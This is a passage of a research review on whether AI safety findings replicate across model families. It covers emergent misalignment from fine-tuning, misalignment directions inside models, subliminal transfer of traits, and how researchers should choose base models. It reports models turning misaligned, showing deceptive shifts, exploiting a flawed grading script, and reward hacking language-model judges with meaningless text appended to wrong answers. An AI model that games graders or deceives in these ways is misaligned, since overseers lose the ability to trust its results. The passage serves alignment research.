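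Li and colleagues also found a pattern that did hold across families. They measured how close each test prompt was to the training data in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data drew more harmful answers in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. The models included several from Qwen, one Gemma and one Olmo. Li and colleagues report the best layer for each combination, which makes the correlation look somewhat stronger, although many other layers gave similar results. The relation between closeness to the training data and harmfulness is therefore a better candidate for a general finding than any particular rate of misalignment.

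The choice of measure can hide an effect or change its apparent size. Insecure code produced a score of zero on the original eight questions, but Domingues and colleagues found a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Across their experiments, deception was the behaviour that most often differed between models with identical scores on the eight questions. Gemma-4-31B had a low average shift but a shift of 0.425 in deception.

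There is less evidence on training length. Both teams made one pass through the data, but their learning rates and datasets differed, so their models may have learned different amounts. In GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein removed about three quarters of the misalignment just by using a much lower learning rate. But with medical advice, misalignment appeared early in training, when models had learned about 39 percent of the task on average, so overtraining can't be the whole explanation.

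It is unresolved whether emergent misalignment varies with model size. Dickson (2025), as summarised in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), found that misalignment in smaller models stayed well under 1 percent, with no significant difference between two families and no reliable trend with size. Domingues and colleagues found no clear trend either. Neither team tested models above 70 billion parameters, so both results are compatible with a threshold above that size. The relation with size may also depend on the family. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tested resistance to harmful requests rather than emergent misalignment, reports that larger models were safer in the Gemma family and less safe in the Qwen and Llama families, though the Gemma trend rests on only two models.

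### Misalignment directions in four families

Interpretability researchers ask whether misalignment has the same internal form in different models. A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which defines a point in a high-dimensional space. If fine-tuning that makes a model misaligned moves those points in a consistent direction, researchers can try subtracting that direction to undo the change in behaviour.

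Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models on the same insecure code. For each model, he subtracted the average activations before fine-tuning from the average after it and called the difference the misalignment direction. He then subtracted that direction from the model's activations while it answered 115 prompts and counted the answers that still contained code.

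| Model | Answers with code | After subtracting the direction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83 | 32 | 51 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 32 | 38 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 55 | 17 | 38 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 | 28 | 21 |

A big enough push in any direction might disturb a model, so Syed also tried random directions of the same size. In Llama, Qwen and Ministral, these changed the count by two answers at most. In Gemma, one random direction removed at least half as much code as the real one, although three others didn't. The causal effect therefore replicated clearly in three families and less clearly in Gemma.

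The effect that replicated, though, is unwanted code. A model that answers a question about power with a Python function is malfunctioning but not necessarily misaligned, and the count even includes answers to 15 prompts about coding. This probably explains why Syed found large effects in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein found no consistent misalignment below 200 billion.

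Syed also tested whether a direction found in one family works in another. Because each model has its own internal space, he first fitted a linear map from one model's space to the other's, using the same prompts for both. Of the twelve transfers, six removed a substantial amount of code. Qwen's direction reduced the number of Llama's answers containing code by 46, and Gemma's direction reduced Qwen's by 43. Llama's direction had no effect on any other model, and no other model's direction had any effect on Gemma.

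All six successful transfers failed at least one control, so this lopsided pattern doesn't show that the transferred directions carried anything specific to misalignment. In every case, a random direction of the same size removed at least half as much code as the transferred one. Random directions did almost nothing at the size of Qwen's own direction, so the transferred directions were probably much larger, and a vector that large may suppress code whichever way it points. The results don't support using one family's direction to repair another family's models.

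A direction may not carry over between two datasets in the same model. In Olmo 3.1, Li and colleagues found that the directions from training on medical advice and on financial advice were similar (a cosine similarity of 0.77), while those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned. They saw the same split between chat-style data and code in Qwen, so there is some evidence from two model families that directions depend on the dataset.

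### Subliminal learning

Failure to transfer across model families is part of the finding in subliminal learning, whereas in emergent misalignment a failure in a second family counts against a general claim. Cloud and colleagues (2025) told a model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers alone, and the student often came to prefer owls too. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Cloud and colleagues found this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model.

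The claim that subliminal learning happens within many model families has held up so far. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested matched teacher-student pairs from several families, including Qwen and Llama, and found similar patterns in each, including a tendency for students to pick up related preferences as well as the teacher's own. A separate claim is that a trait rarely passes from one family to another. Testing this requires pairing teachers and students from different families, which takes more pairs. Four families give twelve mixed pairs, counting each direction separately, compared with four matched pairs.

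Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain why mixed pairs fail. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in roughly one direction. This shift makes the teacher talk about cats, as a similar shift would in any model, and also slightly changes which numbers it writes, in a way specific to that teacher. A student with the same parameters can best imitate the numbers by learning the same shift, so it also acquires the love of cats. In a different model, the shift that produces talk about cats affects numbers differently, so training on the teacher's numbers doesn't move the student towards that shift.

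Researchers tested this explanation by adding a trait's direction to a model and checking whether the model then predicted another model's output better. Olmo 3's directions made it worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen2.5. Olmo 3 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think share a base model, and the directions helped each predict the other's output. These results support the explanation, but the tests measured only prediction and didn't check whether traits passed between models.

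*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) gives a related account, in which the teacher behaves much like a random network when it generates the data, so the teacher and student must start from the same initial weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer between copies of the same checkpoint was weak early in pretraining and rose sharply later. Sharing parameters is therefore not enough, and both models also need abilities that develop during pretraining.

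Training on one model's outputs can pass its preferences to a model from another family, but much more weakly than to one from the same family. Feng and colleagues had a cat-loving Qwen2.5-7B write one million number sequences and trained two student models on them. The Qwen student then named the cat as its favourite animal in 57 to 80 percent of answers, depending on the settings. A Llama-3.1-8B student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had one seed, but a smaller version with two seeds showed the same gap. An effect this small would be easy to miss with 10,000 sequences, a common number in these studies.

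Traits transfer between families more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. In one experiment, a teacher model favourable to Catholicism answered everyday questions, and filters removed any answer that seemed to show this trait. Feng and colleagues found that about one example in 200 still contained words such as "grace" or "reverence". A student from any family can learn from such words, so this transfer doesn't contradict the explanation for transfer through numbers.

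A failure to transfer can also come from the training settings. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argued that the effect depends on LoRA. In Feng and colleagues' experiments with about 26,000 sequences, a student trained with the smallest possible LoRA add-on named the cat 87 percent of the time, compared with only 3 percent for one trained by changing all its parameters. But full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when the researchers used far more data. By choosing a better learning rate, they also transferred a preference for kangaroos between copies of Qwen2.5-7B, which Cloud and colleagues had reported as a failure. Training settings may also explain failures between families, although the gap between the Qwen and Llama students is hard to attribute to settings because both used the same ones.

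### Reward hacking when a model is the judge

When a language model grades the answers during reinforcement learning, the model in training can learn to write wrong answers that the judge accepts, a form of reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers added short, meaningless text to wrong answers. With additions that a model might realistically produce, the highest acceptance rates were 27.5 to 58 percent for judges built on Llama and at most 23 percent for those built on Qwen or Gemma. When the researchers searched for the most effective additions, judges accepted more than 90 percent of the wrong answers in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and test. All three families share the weakness, but they differ in how easily a model in training would discover it.

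### From small open models to frontier models

Most of these experiments use open models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, while the systems that worry safety researchers most are larger, closed and more heavily post-trained. When small models from several families show the same effect, one developer's data is less likely to have caused it. This agreement is much weaker evidence against causes that all small open models share, including their size.

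Agreement across model families can be misleading if all the models tested are small, as emergent misalignment shows. Insecure code did not consistently misalign any of the nine open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters in Schreiber and Goldstein's study. A researcher who had tested only those nine would have seen three families agree and had good reason to call the effect rare. But GPT-4o, the study's one closed model, had a gap of 2.38, larger than the average for any open model except DeepSeek-V3.1.

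One closed model can't show how closed models behave in general, and this one, from August 2024, is several generations behind the current frontier. Schreiber and Goldstein say they could not test others because Anthropic and Google don't offer fine-tuning to outsiders. Newer models may also be less susceptible. The two most recent models in Domingues and colleagues' benchmark had the smallest shifts, although one of those results may be due to LoRA.

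Studies that don't require fine-tuning can include many more closed models. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compared 26 closed models with 46 open-weight ones. The median closed model violated safety rules in 23.7 percent of cases, and the median open one in 72.8 percent. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), which covers 24 models, closed models averaged 4.05 for alignment and open ones 3.41, and open models had the nine lowest scores. Rates of unsafe behaviour measured on open models therefore probably overestimate the rates for closed ones.

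Openness itself is probably not the reason, since OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B came seventh of the 24 and the old proprietary GPT-3.5 Turbo broke the robot-safety rules 93.3 percent of the time. Differences in post-training would explain both cases better. Closed models also differ from one another. In a study of 13 frontier models that Gupta and Joshi summarise, models exploited a flawed grading script in 0 to 22.3 percent of attempts, depending on the model.

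These figures describe how models behave as released, not how much a given intervention would change them. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with higher initial alignment scores lost more when trained on insecure code (a correlation of −0.60), but the initial score didn't predict the gap between the insecure and secure versions (−0.15). Well-aligned models seem to lose more from fine-tuning of any kind, and there is no sign that the insecurity of the code harms them more than it harms other models.

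Findings about a model's internals are the hardest to test across model families, because outsiders can't see the internal activity of a closed model. Developers can, and OpenAI researchers have reported features in GPT-4o that correspond to a misaligned persona. That supports the broad idea that misalignment can be identified inside larger models too, but it doesn't test the directions that Syed found in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

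## How should an alignment researcher choose base models?

Because outsiders can't inspect the internals of closed models, most alignment researchers work with models they can download. They disagree about which ones to use and how many, partly because on a fixed budget, each run on a second model means one fewer run on the first.

### The case for one default family

Results are easier to compare when everyone uses the same model. Domingues and colleagues complain that studies of emergent misalignment use different datasets, models and fine-tuning settings, which makes it hard to say why their results differ. A shared default model would remove one of those differences. It would also let teams build on each other's work directly. If one team finds a direction inside Qwen3-8B, another can use it as is on the same model, but would have to translate it to use it on Llama.

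Software often supports some model families before others. *Model Selection Guide*, a chapter of an online interpretability textbook, lists uneven support in TransformerLens as one of Llama's drawbacks. TransformerLens is a popular library for reading and changing a model's internal activity. In the launch post for Olmo 3, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the model with Ettinger and colleagues, asked the makers of Tinker, a fine-tuning service, to add it. He pointed out that they already offered Qwen, which has a very similar architecture.

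Qwen also covers more needs than most families. Qwen3 models range from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, most are dense, and they can answer directly or after reasoning at length. A team can therefore test the effect of size or of reasoning without switching to another developer's models. The models are also strong for their size, and Lambert wrote in the same post that Qwen had little competition at around 32 billion parameters.

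Using only one or two models leaves more compute for repeated runs. Domingues and colleagues used 104 runs for their main comparison. With the same number, they could have trained two models on every dataset with four seeds each, which would have taught them much more about chance variation but much less about how models differ.

Studies that use the same default model family are less comparable than they seem, because the default version keeps changing. Some use Qwen2.5 and others use Qwen3 or Qwen3.8, and the emergent-misalignment benchmark showed that two Qwen generations can react very differently. Results are comparable when researchers use the same checkpoint, but few researchers want to keep using one that is two years old.

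### The case for several families and open data

If everyone uses the same default model, its quirks affect everyone's results, and many papers that agree may all be repeating the same mistake. In response to the random-reward results, Lambert recommended repeating experiments on more open models. In the same Interconnects post, he suggested that the problem comes partly from small budgets, because short reinforcement-learning runs mostly draw out what a base model can already do. He expected much longer runs to teach new behaviour. If he is right, the choice of base model should matter less in large experiments, but most academics can't afford those.

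Testing a second model family can show that a result isn't peculiar to the first. To trace the result to its cause in training, researchers also need the training data and checkpoints. Leon Bergen, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, told Ai2 that with Olmo his team didn't have to guess which part of training produced an effect. They were "able to intervene on a component and measure the effect" against Ai2's own checkpoints. Goodfire calls fully open systems necessary "model organisms" for alignment research, comparing them to the mice and fruit flies used in biology.

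Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports that Yuan He, then at Oxford, found that models treat supposedly equivalent facts differently depending on how often the people or things involved appear in the pretraining data. He says that only Olmo made the work possible, because it is fully open. Ai2 says in a later post that independent researchers have used its releases to uncover unintended behaviours and gaps in medical knowledge.

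Ai2 has an interest in Olmo's success, and Lambert led its post-training until June 2026. Still, their argument is sound for questions about training data, since nobody outside Alibaba can remove a dataset from Qwen's pretraining and measure the effect. That isn't a reason for everyone to switch to Olmo, because Olmo's quirks would then replace Qwen's. Researchers could look for the causes of those quirks in the data, but they would still have results from only one family.

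### Where published advice conflicts

Researchers recommend different models. *Model Selection Guide* suggests Llama for work that needs a capable model or good factual recall, but warns about its licence and memory use (about 32 gigabytes for Llama-3-8B, versus 8 for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma). Kyle O'Brien, of the safety lab Geodesic Research, recommends Nvidia's Nemotron 3 for people who want to do their own post-training. In notes that PodRocket carried in 2026, Lambert wrote that Google's Gemma 4 models tie with or beat Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 models of the same size, although Qwen had been the default at those sizes for years.

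This is partly because the textbook's list stops at models that are now several generations old, and partly because of differences in purpose. O'Brien's team gives models new beliefs by training them on invented documents, and then continues with ordinary instruction tuning. They found that the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 acts on those beliefs and is as capable as a version without them. A smaller model might not act on the beliefs, or might be less capable than a version without them.

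O'Brien acknowledges that this approach takes more effort and compute than training a LoRA add-on through Tinker, and that results come back more slowly. Storing 120 billion parameters at the usual two bytes each takes 240 gigabytes, the memory of three high-end processors, before any training starts. For a student with a single processor, the advice to use a small Qwen or Gemma model is better, even if O'Brien is right about which model gives the most realistic results.

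### Matching the model to the claim

Much of the disagreement goes away once a researcher has decided what the paper will claim.

| Claim | Models needed |
|---|---|
| This behaviour can occur in a language model | one, with a proper control |
| This is how model M produces the behaviour | M, studied in depth |
| This monitor works on the model we deploy | the deployed model |
| This method makes models safer or more capable | several families |
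| This training data causes the behaviour | an open-data model, trained with and without the data |

An explanation of how one model works is often more valuable than a shallow comparison of five. Finding out which parts of a model produce a behaviour can take months, and the methods may carry over to other models even when the details of the explanation don't. A researcher who studies one model only has to avoid claiming in the abstract that a result from, say, Qwen3-8B holds for language models in general.

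A general claim about a method needs to be tested on the most models, because other people will apply the method to models the researcher did not test. A researcher who can test only two or three families should name them and limit the claim to them.

Testing a claim about training data requires a second model trained without that data. Ai2's Olmicro makes such experiments practical at a small scale, even when the change comes at the start of pretraining. Pretraining the 275-million-parameter model takes about a day on eight processors, so a laboratory with one eight-processor machine could pretrain two versions that differ in a single dataset over a weekend. The 2.7-billion-parameter model takes about a week on 128 processors, which is more than a hundred times as much computing.

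Findings on small models may not hold for large ones, but Olmicro comes in five sizes, so researchers can check for a trend as size increases. Ai2 fitted a line to the average benchmark scores of the four smaller models, and it predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. Nobody has shown that harmful behaviour grows as smoothly as benchmark scores do, and emergent misalignment gives some reason to doubt that it does.

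### Three more runs

Suppose a small team has fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and found a direction in its activations. Subtracting this direction lowers the rate of harmful answers by 30 percentage points. The team has the resources for three more runs, each of which involves fine-tuning a model and repeating the analysis.

The team could spend all three runs on new seeds for Qwen3-8B. If results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 6 points (an invented figure), four runs reduce the uncertainty about the average effect on this model from 6 points to 3. That hardly matters for an effect of 30 points, but it would matter a lot for an effect of 8, which a single run can't reliably distinguish from zero. However, new seeds repeat only the fine-tuning, so all four runs share the same pretraining.

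Alternatively, the team could test Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and, as a size check, Qwen3-4B. Gemma-3-4B is half the size of the original Qwen model, so its size could explain a missing effect. If the effect is also missing in Qwen3-4B, small size is a likely reason. If Qwen3-4B shows the effect, the team should suspect something about Gemma or a mistake in the set-up, such as a poor learning rate or chat template.

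We can estimate how much each plan helps to predict the effect in a new family. Let the true effects vary between families with a standard deviation of $\sigma_F = 12$ points, also invented, and between seeds with $\sigma_S = 6$. After $n$ runs on Qwen3-8B alone, the typical error in predicting another family's true effect is

$$\sqrt{2\sigma_F^2 + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{n}}$$

because Qwen and the new family each differ from the average. This is 18.0 points after one run and 17.2 after four. With one run on each of three families, the team can predict from their average instead, and the error becomes

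$$\sqrt{\sigma_F^2 + \frac{\sigma_F^2 + \sigma_S^2}{3}}$$

or 14.3 points. That is better but still large. The bigger benefit is that the team gets some idea of $\sigma_F$ itself, which it couldn't learn from any number of runs on Qwen.

The last plan is to use all three runs on Olmo 3 7B and search its training data. One run would test whether the effect appears in the finished base model, and a second would start from the checkpoint saved just before midtraining. If only the finished model shows the effect, the team can begin its search with the later stages, which contain about 150 billion tokens, compared with nearly 6 trillion in pretraining. The third run could repeat whichever result was less clear. This plan offers the best chance of explaining the effect, but it is also the riskiest. If Olmo 3 doesn't show the effect, the team will have nothing to trace in the training data and will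 have learned about only one new family.

The second plan is the best of the three for most teams with an effect this large, but it would be better with Olmo 3 7B instead of Gemma as one of the two new families. The team can still use Qwen3-4B to check whether the effect holds at a different size. If the effect appears in Olmo, the team or anyone else can later look for its origin in Olmo's training data without starting again on a new model. A team whose first result was only 8 points should run at least one more seed on Qwen before testing other models. If the paper will be about how Qwen3-8B works, the team may learn more by spending the money on a closer study of that model.

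The team could test Llama first and use the result to decide what to do next, as long as it writes down its plan for each outcome beforehand. Otherwise it will be tempted to stop if the finding holds and keep testing if it doesn't.

### When the open-data model is too weak

When Olmo 3 was released in November 2025, Lambert put its 32-billion-parameter base model in the same range as Qwen2.5 and its reasoning models within one or two points of the corresponding Qwen3 models. Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, found the base models comparable to open-weight models in areas such as question answering but behind in mathematics and code. He suggests that licensing may be partly responsible, because developers that publish their data have to leave out sources they can't license for commercial use, and developers that keep it secret don't face the same pressure.

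In *Farewell Ai2* (Interconnects, June 2026), Lambert described the Olmo models as "far from the frontier in performance", even for their size, and wrote that fully open post-training methods were falling further behind. He still considers the models valuable research infrastructure, and reports that many graduate students at a leading university told him they were building on Olmo.

How much a base model's capability matters depends on the behaviour being studied. Li and colleagues easily found emergent misalignment in an Olmo model, and the fine-tuning needed to produce it is simple. Capability matters more in a study of agents that sabotage long programming tasks. A model that can't complete such a task can't sabotage it in an interesting way, so the researcher would see no sabotage and could easily mistake incompetence for good behaviour.

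Before starting any runs, the researcher can check how often each candidate model succeeds at the underlying task. If the open-data model almost never succeeds, it is better to use an easier version of the task for every family.

### Llama has aged as a comparison

Llama was the most prominent open-weight family before DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, according to Williams (2025) in the newsletter Understanding AI. It became the usual second family in papers about Qwen. Then Llama 4 was poorly received, and Meta backed away from releasing its best models, according to Softcoded's *Open House*. The Llama 4 models are also large mixture-of-experts models, which are awkward for interpretability research and too big for many laboratories.

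The newest dense Llama with 4 to 70 billion parameters is therefore still Llama 3.3, from December 2024. Meta released it only as a 70-billion-parameter Instruct model. A team that wants a Llama base model with about 8 billion parameters has to use Llama 3.1, from July 2024. If its results differ from those of a 2026 Qwen, the cause could be the model family or two years of progress in training methods. Qwen2.5, from September 2024, is a fairer comparison.

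Llama 3.3 came out before R1, so it can't have learned from R1's answers, as many later models did. An old Llama may therefore be a more independent check than a new model when a researcher is studying where a habit in long reasoning comes from.

Gemma 4 is now the most obvious replacement, if Lambert is right about its strength. In his notes, he also mentions growing use of Nemotron and of models from Arcee AI, an American start-up. He said in a 2026 Interconnects podcast episode that Nvidia had announced its next model, Nemotron 4 Super, for early 2027. Alibaba never released the base version of its 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Lambert suspects commercial reasons.

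Researchers have no control over the supply of open models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi calls these models "a lifeline for academic research", including his own, and discusses why the United States government might oppose them. A team planning a multi-year project should download and keep the exact checkpoints it uses.

### Will there be another Olmo?

Olmo's future looked doubtful in the spring of 2026. Ai2's chief executive left in March, and by May at least ten former staff, including the core of the Olmo team, had joined Microsoft, according to GeekWire. Ai2's main backer, the Fund for Science and Technology, was also replacing its general annual funding with grants for specific proposals. People familiar with the change told GeekWire they expected the fund to favour practical applications over open foundation models. The fund replied that it was still developing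 its strategy.

Ai2 also has $152 million from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia, awarded in 2025 for five years of work on open models for science. The board chair told GeekWire that the departures did not affect this commitment or any programme planned for 2026. A new computing cluster for the project was running by May. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, has returned to lead Olmo research, with plans for new architectures and larger pretraining runs.

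The releases since then suggest that the work continues. Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing Olmo-core 3*, describes Ai2's new training software as one of the core systems behind the next generation of Olmo, and Olmicro followed on 30 November. But Ai2's news from August to November 2026 mentions no full-sized successor to Olmo 3, and Ettinger and colleagues last updated that family in December 2025, with Olmo 3.1. Bishop (2026) reports that Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million for climate modelling, but that is a thirtieth of the science award, so it is weak evidence of a change in direction.

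Another Olmo therefore seems likely, but it may not suit the same experiments. Ai2 designed the new software for mixture-of-experts models with up to trillions of parameters, and a team with eight processors could do little with a very large Olmo. Olmicro fits on eight processors, but four fifths of its layers replace ordinary attention with a recurrent mechanism that carries a running summary of the text. If a finding about attention heads does not replicate on Olmicro, the architecture is as likely to be the reason as the data.

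Olmo 3 will remain available whatever Ai2 does next, and its data will be as useful for tracing causes in 2028 as it is now. But it will become less representative of current models, just as Llama has. Lambert now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit that aims to build the open science of frontier AI, according to Interconnects, so Olmo may eventually get a fully open rival.

### What authors and reviewers can ask for

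The easiest improvement is for authors to name the model in the title when they have tested only one, as biologists often do with the species. Lambert called his newsletter post *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, so readers can see the result's scope at once. "A deception direction in Qwen3-8B" would be a more accurate title for many interpretability papers than "How language models deceive". If the title would become too long, authors can name the model in the first sentences of the abstract instead.

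Authors should give the exact checkpoint, say whether it is a base or an Instruct version, and explain why they chose it. Choosing a model because it fits on the available hardware is fine. Readers mainly need to know whether the authors tried other models first and dropped them because the effect didn't appear.

A results table is easier to judge if it groups models by ancestry instead of brand and shows each model's score before and after the intervention.

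When a paper makes a general claim, reviewers can ask for either a test on another model family or a narrower claim. This choice matters because requiring five families in every paper would shut out small teams and discourage the slow study of single models. Reviewers should be stricter when a paper proposes a safety method for other people to rely on. Testing such a method on a second family is more useful than running another benchmark on the first, and the paper should report the results even if the method fails there.
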